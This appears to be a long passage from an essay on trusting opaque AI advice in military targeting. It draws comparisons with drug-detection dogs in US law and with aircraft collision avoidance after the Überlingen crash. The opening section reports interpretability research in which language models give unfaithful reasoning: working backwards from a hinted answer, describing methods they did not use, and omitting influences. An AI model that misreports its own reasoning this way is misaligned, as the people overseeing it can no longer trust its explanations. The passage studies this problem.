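A chain of thought can also describe a method that the model did not use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this is probably because the model learned to explain sums from explanations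 that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them.

The school method is still a correct way to add 36 and 59. Anyone who follows it on paper will get 95 and can rely on that answer, even though the model reached it differently.

In a more worrying example from Anthropic, researchers gave Claude a hard calculation, the cosine of a large number, with a hint about the result. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, producing intermediate steps that led to it. A reader who trusted those steps would mistakenly think Claude had derived its answer from them. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, Claude's internal states matched its written steps, so the same model's stated reasoning can be faithful on one question and unfaithful on the next. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes similar work in which researchers probed models' internal states and found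 that some settled on an answer early and then kept producing reasoning.

No officer could check a recommendation this way with the methods of 2025. Anthropic reported that tracing took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words, and captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues examined which internal states a model can report. At each layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they calculated how a small change in the model's internal state would affect the words it went on to produce, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. For each word in the vocabulary, this gave them a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to use that word now or later. They then divided the model's representation of a concept, such as soccer, into a part made up of these patterns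 and a remainder. The reportable part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the representation's variance.

To test which part mattered for reports, they asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Just before it answered, they replaced part of the representation of its choice with the corresponding part for another item. Replacing the reportable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder, adjusted to the same strength, did so in 5%. The model's report therefore depends on its internal state, but mostly on a small part of it.

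Processing that a model cannot report still affects what it does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test with a Spanish passage. After researchers replaced the reportable pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude identified the passage as French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Something similar may explain the arithmetic, although that experiment used a different model. A targeting system could likewise identify a vehicle as a tank through processing that it cannot report, and then give textbook reasons for the identification.

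Gurnee and colleagues describe their method as approximate, and it mainly covers concepts that the model can express in a single token. Anthropic was also studying its own models. The results concern what a model can report, and a model may not report everything it can.

### What explanations do to the people who read them

Even a faithful explanation is of little use to an officer unless it helps her tell good advice from bad. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this by giving people advice from an AI system, some of it wrong, with or without an explanation. The tasks included judging reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

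Larger reviews suggest that explanations raise trust more dependably than they improve decisions. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Whether the system gave an explanation made no significant difference. In 2025, Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis analysed 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Much of this research used older kinds of explanation, such as highlighted words or lists of factors, so the findings may not fully apply to explanations written in fluent prose.

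Experiments with language models have had similar results. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people a model's answers to factual questions and found that explanations increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. Anthropic found that unfaithful reasoning tends to be longer, though Young did not find a consistent link between length and faithfulness across models. If Anthropic's finding holds, readers who take length as a sign of care will sometimes trust the wrong answers most.

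Explanations can increase the number of correct decisions and still be dangerous. Suppose a system gives an officer 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, she accepts 80% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, so she makes the correct decision 74 times. With explanations, she accepts 90% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones, so she makes the correct decision 79 times but accepts 13 wrong recommendations instead of 10. This would be an improvement for film recommendations, but for air strikes, three more wrong approvals could easily outweigh eight more right ones.

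In a maze-solving experiment by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), explanations did lead people to follow an AI's wrong advice less often when the mazes were hard and the explanation made the suggested answer easy to check. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations generally help people decide better only when they make the answer easier to verify. That would explain why citing sources helped in Kim's experiment, since readers can open a source to check an answer but can do little to check a confident paragraph on its own.

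### Whether people meet the standard themselves

People misreport their reasons too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they had chosen on quality, and when the researchers asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly all denied it. This closely resembles Turpin's experiment with option A.

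In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019) applies this research to soldiers. She recounts an experiment in which people who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent, but explained their choice by saying that their mother used it or that they liked the box. People explain their choices more accurately when the influence is noticeable and seems to them a plausible cause. The models in the 2026 tests also disclosed plain cues more often than cues they had to infer.

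Kovite hopes that AI able to explain itself could be easier to correct than people. Before the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, an American aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The person on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. Kovite thinks a machine would be unlikely to reason so circularly, but Claude did something very similar when it worked backwards from the hinted answer to its calculation. Kovite was writing in 2019 and could not have known that popular AI systems would learn to explain themselves largely from human writing.

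John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold algorithms to a double standard. When a judge gives reasons for a sentence, nobody asks what happened in her brain, even though her stated reasons may be incomplete. They conclude that a machine's decisions should be explained as a person's are, by giving reasons and not a full account of its inner workings. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) reply that algorithms should meet a higher standard in some situations, and they discuss automated transport in particular. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, for example, engineers need to know what went wrong inside it because, unlike a human driver's mistake, the fault may be present in thousands of other cars that run the same software.

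Zerilli and colleagues are right that the reasons people give are often not their real ones, and it would be unfair to reject a system for a defect that every commander shares. But armies do not rely on an officer's account of her own reasoning either. They know roughly how people with her training tend to err, her superiors can question her, and she can lose her career if she lies. The threat of punishment does not deter a language model, and its errors may be unlike a person's. But investigators also have more ways to examine a model. They can run it again without a particular report to see whether its recommendation changes, which they cannot do with an officer. It is reasonable to require this test of machines simply because it is possible.

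### Wood on explainable AI in the military

In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), Nathan Wood, who later wrote with Rebera on practical judgment, doubts that even good explanations help soldiers much. He argues that explanations mainly help engineers design a system or find out why it misbehaved. Soldiers need to predict when it will fail, which they can learn by training with it. Many autonomous weapons already in service, such as missile defences that react to an object's speed and heading, contain little or no AI, and their operators manage without explanations. If a weapon operates with no human oversight, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission.

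Wood thinks it is difficult to decide how much to tell a human supervisor. A short explanation leaves out subtle factors that may have decided the case, while a full one takes too long to read in combat and may require an engineer's training. Explanations can also look informative when they are not. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a system marked the parts of a dog photograph that it treated as evidence for different labels, and the markings for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same.

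Wood worries most about false confidence. If a system explains itself, a military may assume that anyone with general training can operate it, or that one course will prepare soldiers for many different systems. The military then treats explainability as a formal requirement to meet, and neglects the long practice with a particular system that teaches operators when to doubt it. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but it is consistent with the evidence that explanations raise trust.

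His case is strongest for weapons that act in seconds, because a soldier under missile attack can do far less with an explanation than a planning staff with an afternoon to consider a proposal. Giving explanations mainly to engineers also has a complication, because an engineer needs to know what actually caused the error. If a model misread a shadow but its explanation cites an old database entry, she will correct the database and leave the fault in place. The officer may be able to use even an unfaithful explanation, because whether the building is a depot matters more to her than how the model reached that conclusion.

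### Reasons as claims to check

In the invented case of Building 31, suppose the model's stated reasons for its proposal were that the building was an army depot, that military vehicles had used it the week before, and that its yard had no civilian entrance. The officer could check each reason without knowing whether it had influenced the model. She would find that the depot entry dated from 2015 and that the report of vehicles mentioned only the town. A new photograph could show whether the yard had a civilian entrance. If it showed army trucks parked inside, that would be evidence for a strike even if trucks had not influenced the model's proposal. She could then record the photograph as her own ground for acting.

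Checking only the facts in the model's answer is not enough, because they can all be true and still mislead. The answer might correctly include trucks on one side of the building but leave out a playground on the other. She should therefore also consider what would show that the building is not a depot, and look for it in a source that the model did not choose. It may help to prompt a fresh copy of the model for the case that the building is a school. If that case is as convincing as the first, she cannot judge what the building is from the fluency or number of the reasons.

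Stated reasons can also reveal a problem. If a chain of thought mentions that the general wants this target, the officer should take that seriously, since a model is unlikely to invent such an influence. The lack of any mention is much weaker evidence that the general's wishes had no effect. Suppose they sway 20% of a system's recommendations, and the reasoning mentions them in 70% of those cases, roughly the average rate in Young's tests. Of every 100 recommendations, 14 are swayed and mention the influence, six are swayed without mentioning it, and 80 are not swayed. If the officer sees no mention, the chance of a hidden influence is 6 in 86, or 7%. At the 25% rate that Anthropic measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would be 16%, only slightly below the 20% chance before she read the reasoning.

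Before approving the strike, she could set aside the recommendation and its confidence score and consider only what she has checked. If that is enough to justify the strike, it does not matter whether the model's stated reasons were the real ones. Otherwise, she is relying on the system's accuracy and needs to know how often it has been right about buildings like this one.

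## Drug-detection dogs: when a track record replaces reasons

A dog that smells drugs in a car can sit down or scratch at the door, but it cannot tell anyone what it smelled. Its handler has no stated reasons to check, so he has to use what he knows of the dog's record to decide whether to search. American courts allow this, although they require a police officer who acts on his own suspicion to give reasons for it.

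### The officer's reasons and the dog's record

Oregon State University's *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an edited version of a US Supreme Court judgment, describes how Cleveland detective Martin McFadden watched two men take turns walking past a shop, looking in its window and returning to the corner to talk. Each did this five or six times. McFadden had spent 30 years catching thieves in the area and suspected they were planning a robbery. He stopped them, patted down their clothes and found a revolver on each. The Court upheld the search because he could point to "specific and articulable facts" that made it reasonable. It required such facts so that a neutral judge could later review an officer's decision, which a judge could not do if the officer had only a hunch.

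In 2006 a Florida officer, William Wheetley, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its number plate had expired. Harris was shaking and had an open can of beer beside him, and he refused to let Wheetley search the truck. Wheetley led his German shepherd, Aldo, around it, and Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley found none of the five drugs Aldo had learned to detect, but he found 200 pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo alerted at the same door handle, and this time Wheetley found nothing of interest.

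To search the truck, Wheetley needed probable cause, a higher standard than the reasonable suspicion McFadden needed for a quick pat-down. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a trained dog's alert could meet that standard. Wheetley still had to give a judge facts and reasons, but most of them were about Aldo's training and tests rather than the truck.

### What the Florida court had demanded

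Florida's Supreme Court had ruled that Wheetley lacked probable cause. According to the judgment on FindLaw, the state court wanted prosecutors to produce the dog's training and certification records, an explanation of those records, and evidence of the handler's training and experience. It also wanted full records of the dog's work in the field, including every alert after which officers found nothing. Such records could reveal that a handler was cueing his dog, or that the dog was reacting to the lingering smell of drugs no longer there. Wheetley had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests, so his file would show no false alerts, however often the dog was wrong.

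Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the US Supreme Court's opinion, objected that the Florida court had turned a matter of common sense into a rigid checklist, which a well-trained new dog would fail just for being new. She also thought field records were misleading. When a dog misses drugs, nobody searches the car, so nobody discovers the mistake. When a dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the officer may have missed something, or the dog may have correctly smelled drugs that were there earlier. Harris regularly made and used methamphetamine, and Wheetley thought Harris had left the smell on the door handle. In a controlled test, the examiners know where the drugs are. Kagan concluded that a court can presume a dog's alert justifies a search if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after such a test, or if the dog has recently passed a training programme that tested it.

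A defendant can challenge that presumption by cross-examining the handler or calling his own experts. He can argue that the tests were too easy or that the dog did badly in them, and he can ask about its record in the field. Even if the dog is generally reliable, he can argue that this alert was not, perhaps because the handler cued the dog or the team was working in unfamiliar conditions. Harris's lawyer had not challenged Aldo's training at the original hearing. When Harris later complained that there had been too little blind testing, in which the handler does not know where the drugs are, the Court said he had raised the point too late.

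The objection would have been a good one, because Wheetley hid the drugs himself in their weekly exercises and so knew where Aldo ought to alert. The training logs recorded that Aldo always found the hidden drugs, but the judgment gives no figure for how often he alerted where there were none.

### What an alert is worth

Suppose a dog alerts to 90% of cars with drugs and 5% of cars without. If it sniffs 10,000 cars on a road where 1 car in 100 carries drugs, it alerts to 90 of the 100 cars with drugs and 495 of the 9,900 without, so only 15% of its 585 alerts are right. On a road where 1 car in 10 carries drugs, the same dog alerts to 900 of the 1,000 cars with drugs and 450 of the 9,000 without, so 67% of its alerts are right.

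For the general formula, let *h* be the share of cars with drugs that the dog alerts to, *f* the share of cars without drugs that it alerts to, and *b* the base rate, meaning the share of cars that carry drugs. Cars that carry drugs and cause an alert make up *h* × *b* of the traffic. Cars that carry none and cause an alert make up *f* × (1 − *b*). The chance that a car carries drugs, given an alert, is therefore:

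*h* × *b* ÷ (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

An alert multiplies the odds that a car carries drugs by *h* ÷ *f*, which is 90 ÷ 5 = 18 for this dog. On the first road, the odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99, which again gives a probability of 15%. The dog's alerts are right more often than not only where more than 1 car in 19 carries drugs.

The false alerts matter much more than the misses. If the dog found drugs every time, its alerts on the first road would be right 17% of the time instead of 15%. If it missed as often as before but gave half as many false alerts, its alerts would be right 27% of the time. Aldo's perfect record of finding hidden drugs was therefore weak evidence without a figure for his false alerts.

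Real base rates are hard to find. In 1998 police in Indianapolis stopped 1,161 cars at checkpoints with drug dogs and made 55 arrests for drug offences, a rate of 4.7%. If the police missed some drugs, as they may have, the true base rate was higher. At 4.7%, the invented dog's alerts would be right 47% of the time. The Supreme Court ruled these checkpoints unconstitutional in 2000 because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. An officer who uses a dog only on cars he already suspects will usually face a higher base rate, so Harris's shaking hands made Aldo's alert more credible than the same alert to a random truck.

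Kagan was right that controlled tests measure *h* and *f* better than field records do, but they can't measure *b*, which field records reflect despite their faults. In 2011 the Chicago Tribune reported that police in the city's suburbs found drugs or drug equipment after 44% of alerts, but after 27% when the driver was Hispanic. Some of the cars where police found nothing may have smelled of drugs, but that doesn't obviously explain the lower rate for Hispanic drivers. Handlers could have cued their dogs, or officers could have called for a dog on weaker grounds when the driver was Hispanic. A certificate from a training school would not reveal either problem.

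Whether 47% or even 15% is enough also depends on what "probable cause" means, and the Supreme Court has always declined to give a number.

### What the handler believes

In 2011 Lisa Lit, Julie Schweitzer and Anita Oberbauer of the University of California, Davis, published a test of how much handlers influence dogs' alerts. Eighteen teams, each a handler and a dog that detected drugs, explosives or both, searched four rooms of a church twice, making 144 searches. The researchers told the handlers that the rooms might contain the dogs' target scents and that, in two rooms, red paper marked the location of the scent. No room contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was a mistake. The researchers also hid sausages and tennis balls in two rooms to tempt the dogs, in one case by the red paper.

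Handlers reported 225 alerts, and only 21 of the 144 searches ended without one. In the marked rooms, they reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else. The paper, which meant something only to the handlers, affected where they reported alerts more than the sausages and balls did.

The study was small, and because there was nothing to find, it could not measure how well the dogs detect drugs. The researchers had deliberately misled the handlers, so the study's rate of false alerts is not a valid *f* for an ordinary traffic stop. They also recorded what the handlers reported, so the dogs may have responded to their handlers' cues, or the handlers may have reported alerts that the dogs never gave. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* warns that both mistakes can happen in real work and lead to improper searches. The harm to a driver searched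 without good reason is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Blind training could reduce cueing, while having someone else review a video of the search could catch an invented alert.

A dog's record also depends on its handler. *You Are Not My Handler!* compared how nine dogs performed with each of two handlers. The dogs detected significantly fewer targets and were distracted more often with the second handler, and three would not work for that handler at all. In *Insights from the field*, one handler says that a gun fires the same for anyone, but his dog would not give 100% for someone else. Part of Aldo's record came from a 120-hour course he took with a different handler before he began working with Wheetley.

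A track record also may not carry over to a slightly different task. *Canine Olfaction* reports a study of dogs that had learned to detect potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some explosives. When researchers presented four explosive mixtures containing it, 87% of the dogs missed at least one. Someone who knew only that these dogs reliably detected potassium chlorate would have expected them to detect the mixtures too.

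### Whether suspicion needs an explanation

In *Plausible Cause*, Brennan-Marquez (2017) imagines a "Contraband Detector", software that gives police the addresses of homes likely to contain illegal weapons. It is right 80% of the time, but it uses more than 100 variables and officers do not know which ones mattered. Brennan-Marquez argues that a judge should refuse a warrant if the officers can offer only the 80% figure. Probable cause requires a plausible explanation of why the facts point to a crime, and the judge must be able to compare that explanation with the best innocent one.

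Brennan-Marquez separates plausibility from probability with an example about electricity. Suppose that in 80% of past cases, people whose homes used ten times the normal amount were making drugs. The theory makes sense, but the resident might be a keen cook or run a computer server, and an officer cannot use the electricity figure alone to tell these cases apart. He also discusses *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), in which police with a warrant for a tavern searched its customers and found heroin on a man who had been playing pinball. The Supreme Court ruled that his presence in the tavern was not enough to justify the search. Brennan-Marquez doubts the result would have changed even if a study had shown that 51% of the afternoon customers were involved with drugs.

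He would require explanations mainly because judges have to protect other things besides accuracy. A prediction might be accurate because it relies on race, religion or membership of a political group, and a judge who sees only the address cannot tell whether it does. He also expects officers to behave better when they know they will have to explain themselves.

Brennan-Marquez nevertheless accepts dogs. An alert has two main explanations, drugs or a mistake by the dog, and an officer can choose between them by considering the dog's test results and the circumstances. This is hard to reconcile with his view of the Contraband Detector, whose outputs also have two main explanations, a weapon or an error. He could reply that a handler can see when something is wrong with a dog, for instance if it is tired or has just been given a treat, while officers who do not know what the software relied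 on cannot tell when to doubt it.

Andrew Selbst (2017) disputes this in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, arguing that an explanation is useful only if it answers a particular concern. When police act on an anonymous tip, the concern is that the caller may be lying or mistaken. The Supreme Court has rejected an unsupported tip and accepted one after police had confirmed some of its details, and it did not require a full account of how the caller knew in either case. For software, the comparable evidence would be its past accuracy and whether outsiders can audit it. If the concern is race, an auditor can change that input, hold the others constant and see whether the output changes.

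Selbst still wants a judge involved, mainly to notice what the software has left out. In a 1989 case, agents became suspicious of a man who flew from Honolulu to Miami, stayed for 48 hours, and paid for his tickets with a roll of $20 notes. If the Super Bowl had been in Miami that weekend, a person might have thought of an innocent reason for the trip that a program had not been trained to take into account.

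Selbst seems right that reliability can be established without seeing inside the system, and the dog cases support his view. But an audit can detect only the problems that somebody thought to look for. Brennan-Marquez's strongest point is that nobody can list in advance every improper ground for a search, and an officer who has to explain himself may reveal one that no auditor would have tested for. Berman, in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, observes that courts have consistently found statistics of this kind too general to justify suspicion of an individual when people rather than computers produce them. Dogs are a partial exception. Crespo argues that probable cause can include different frameworks and standards for different kinds of evidence. On that view, a court could judge a detective by his reasons and a dog by its error rates without contradicting itself.

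### The gatecrasher

Philosophers discuss a similar puzzle about verdicts. In 1977 L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator, and their only evidence is that he was there. The chance that he did not pay is 50.1%. Civil courts usually decide for whichever side is more likely to be right, so the organisers should win, and by the same reasoning they could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. Most people find this unacceptable, yet they would probably accept the word of a witness who says he saw the man climb the fence, even knowing that such witnesses are wrong 30% of the time.

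David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered an explanation in 2012. They call evidence sensitive when it would probably have been different if the accusation had been false. If the man had bought a ticket, the witness would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence, but the attendance figures would have been practically the same.

This describes the difference well but doesn't explain why a court should care about it. If 999 of the 1,000 spectators had not paid, the attendance figures would still be insensitive, but they would be right far more often than the witness. Enoch and his colleagues agree that courts shouldn't accept more wrong verdicts just to have sensitive evidence. They think sensitivity matters because of incentives. If a court will find against anyone who was at the rodeo, buying a ticket doesn't protect a spectator, so the law gives him no reason to buy one.

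Some dispute that the two kinds of evidence differ so much. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer had already argued in 2003 that all evidence is statistical in the end. Courts trust a witness because people in her position are usually right, which is also a generalisation about a group. The incentive argument also depends on people thinking ahead about what evidence a court would accept, and few spectators at the gate do that. The argument still applies reasonably well to searches. If police may search everyone in a tavern because half the customers use drugs, the other half cannot avoid a search by staying off drugs.

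By this test, a dog's alert is good evidence even though the dog cannot give reasons. If a car had no drugs in it, there is a 95% chance that the invented dog would not have alerted. The fact that 1 car in 10 on that road carries drugs is insensitive, because it would be true whatever was in this car. An alert that the handler cued is also insensitive, because his belief that the car held drugs would have produced the alert even if it held none. Software can produce both kinds of evidence. A prediction based on a man buying a gun depends on what he did, but a Lavender score that rose because war had forced him to change phones would have risen whether or not he was a fighter.

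But sensitivity alone does not make an alert trustworthy. If only 1 car in 100 carries drugs, 85% of the hypothetical dog's alerts are wrong.

### Operators as handlers

Nathan Wood, who compared operators with animal handlers in his work with Rebera, develops the comparison for military AI in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026). He argues that soldiers should think of themselves as handlers of opaque systems, not as users. His model is the combat assault dog, which a soldier releases to attack, rather than the sniffer dog. The handler relies on his familiarity with the dog and is responsible for deciding when to take off the muzzle.

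Wood wants handlers to join a system's training before anyone deploys it. They should learn what data it trains on, what mistakes it makes and how its developers correct them. They should also try to trick or break it in a wide range of settings, so that they know its limits first-hand and expect trouble in any new environment. In the field, handlers must stop an attack they think too dangerous for civilians, even if an officer has told them to use the system. Afterwards, they should help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. Wood holds handlers responsible for what the system does, whereas Simpson would move most of the responsibility to the people who tested and approved it.

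Wood describes several ways the comparison fails. A dog's mistake usually has a local cause, such as fear, and affects one dog. Software may fail because of a programming error, poisoned training data or enemy jamming, and if many weapons share it, they may all fail together. Soldiers may also grow too fond of machines meant to take risks in their place. Wood cites a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a damaged robot. He suggests keeping the AI program separate from its vehicle, so that a soldier can lose the vehicle without losing his partner. Wood also doubts that a machine could be sincere with its handler in the way a dog can.

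A police dog learns alongside one or two people over months, but few of the soldiers who later rely on a large AI model could attend its training, because a company may train it once for all its customers. They could still take part when the military adapts the model to a particular task, and they could practise trying to make the finished system fail.

A more serious concern is how far to trust the handler's "gut feelings", which Wood considers especially valuable when there is no time to check anything else. He acknowledges in a note that knowing an animal well does not always make a person better at predicting its behaviour. The handlers in Lit's study worked with their dogs regularly, yet still reported alerts where a piece of paper had led them to expect one. An officer who expects to find tanks in a wood could misread a familiar system in the same way. A military could test handlers'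 gut feelings by mixing known errors into a system's outputs during exercises, without telling the handlers which outputs were wrong. If a handler doubts the wrong outputs no more often than the right ones, his feel for the system does not help him spot its errors, however long he has worked with it.

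## Aircraft collision avoidance: a duty to obey without asking why

An airline pilot may be half a minute from a collision when the cockpit's collision avoidance system announces "climb, climb". The system gives no reasons, and international rules require the pilot to obey it even if an air traffic controller is telling him to descend. Regulators made that duty clear only after two planes collided over southern Germany in 2002, killing 71 people, because one crew followed the system while the other followed a controller.

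### How the instruction reaches the pilot

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works without help from the ground. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate each aircraft's distance, direction and altitude. As Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, TCAS then extends the flight paths in straight lines to calculate when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be at that point. If both the time and the distance are small, it compares a climb with a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and selects the direction that leaves more space.

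The pilot first hears "traffic, traffic", which warns him to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, he hears a resolution advisory such as "climb, climb", and a dial shows in green how fast he should climb. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, but each crew hears only its own instruction.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

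On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying north from Bergamo, and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people aboard was flying west from Moscow. Both were at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both because his colleague was resting, which managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had removed the visual collision warning from his screen, and he was busy with a late Airbus and a faulty telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone.

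Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, used cockpit recordings, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer to reconstruct what followed. The times below come from their *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
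| 36 | The Tupolev's crew, beginning to descend, hears "climb, climb"; the Boeing's crew hears "descend, descend" and obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | The Boeing's crew hears "increase descent" |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent"; the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | The Tupolev's crew hears "increase climb" |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

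In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on that flight said, "It says climb." The captain answered, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The controller's second call then ended the discussion. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, so he reported the Boeing at 36,000 feet when it had already dropped about 400 feet.

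Either instruction would probably have prevented the collision if only one crew had moved. The Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had stayed level and the Boeing had kept to the first rate it was given, 1,500 feet a minute, they would have been roughly 750 feet apart. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The BFU notes that the Tupolev's crew did not consider that the other crew had very likely received a matching instruction. They could not have learned this from the word "climb", only from training, and they had never practised with TCAS in a simulator.

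This version of TCAS could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending almost level with each other, so neither crew got a reversal. Engineers later changed the logic to handle such cases, and Europe made the revised version compulsory for airliners from December 2015.

### Which instruction comes first

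ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, had already said in a 1997 training text that a pilot who receives contradictory instructions from a controller and TCAS should follow TCAS (quoted in ICAO, 2002). But ICAO's main operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The Tupolev's manual ranked lookout and controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collision and called a climb advisory a "recommendation". Another page prohibited manoeuvring against such an advisory. The BFU listed such contradictions among the causes of the accident.

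A near-collision between two airliners over Japan in January 2001 had already given warning of the danger. A controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS, and one crew manoeuvred against its TCAS advisory. People on board were injured. Investigators published their report on 12 July 2002, 11 days after Überlingen. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes how the agency then asked governments for urgent action and rewrote its procedures.

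ICAO's revised *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2003) requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and forbids them to manoeuvre the opposite way. Once the pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. This rule depends on a radio call, which the Boeing's crew could not make for 23 seconds because the frequency was busy. The BFU therefore recommended sending advisories to controllers automatically.

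A pilot may refuse a TCAS advisory if obeying it would endanger the aeroplane, and warnings of a stall, windshear or the ground take priority over it. These exceptions mostly concern dangers that the TCAS calculation leaves out. Seeing the other aircraft no longer justifies ignoring an advisory. German guidance from 2000 had let a pilot do so if he could see the traffic and judged that he did not need to manoeuvre. The Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing almost a minute before the collision, but nobody can reliably judge another aircraft's height at night from its lights. FlightGlobal reports safety advice to obey even with an aircraft in view, because it may not be the one that triggered the advisory.

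ICAO also kept the clause about the pilot's best judgement, although the BFU thought it gave pilots a freedom incompatible with how TCAS works. Read with the new duties, the clause probably protects a pilot in an unforeseen emergency, but it is a poor reason to reconsider every advisory. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, publishes the same duty to follow advisories and the same safety exception in *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*.

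### A table in place of rules

Engineers wrote TCAS as a large set of rules that people can read but cannot always explain. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) says that the system contains rules "whose justification has been lost". The rules are also hard to change, as Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) point out in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*. TCAS's successor, ACAS X, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory helped develop for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), replaces the rules with a table of numbers.

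The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the current state, the action taken and chance. Each state records the aircraft's positions and speeds, and the model may need 10 million states. The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. The designers assign a large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to issuing an advisory, reversing it or demanding a steeper climb.

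A method called dynamic programming then finds the best action in each state by working backwards. At the moment of a possible collision, the computer knows the cost of every state, because the aircraft either collide or miss. For the step before, it calculates the expected cost of each action *a* in each state *s*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s′*)

Here *c* is the immediate cost of the action, *P* is the probability that it leads to state *s′*, and *V*(*s′*) is the lowest expected cost from *s′* onwards. The computer stores the action with the lowest expected cost, along with that cost, then moves back another step.

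Suppose a collision has a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory has a penalty of 1. If staying level carries a 2% chance of collision and climbing carries 0.05%, the expected penalty is 20 for staying level and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for climbing, so the table contains "climb". If staying level carries only a 0.1% chance, its expected penalty is 1, and the table contains no advisory, although climbing would be slightly safer. The designers have to accept some risk to avoid constant alarms.

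Kochenderfer and colleagues report that a desktop computer can finish the whole calculation in about 10 minutes and that the table takes up about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the aircraft's state once a second, allowing for sensor errors, and looks up what to do in the table.

An engineer can read any entry in the table, but each one summarises more possible flight paths than there are particles in the universe, so nobody could survey the steps behind it. ACAS X is therefore opaque in Durán and Formanek's sense. But people can still examine its purpose. A regulator who thinks the designers accepted too much risk in exchange for fewer alarms can challenge how they weighed the two without reading the table.

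### Testing a system nobody can read through

Engineers usually measure a collision-avoidance system by its risk ratio, the number of near collisions in simulated encounters when the system is used divided by the number when it is not. They count a near collision when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They generate the encounters from statistical models of how aircraft fly, built from radar recordings.

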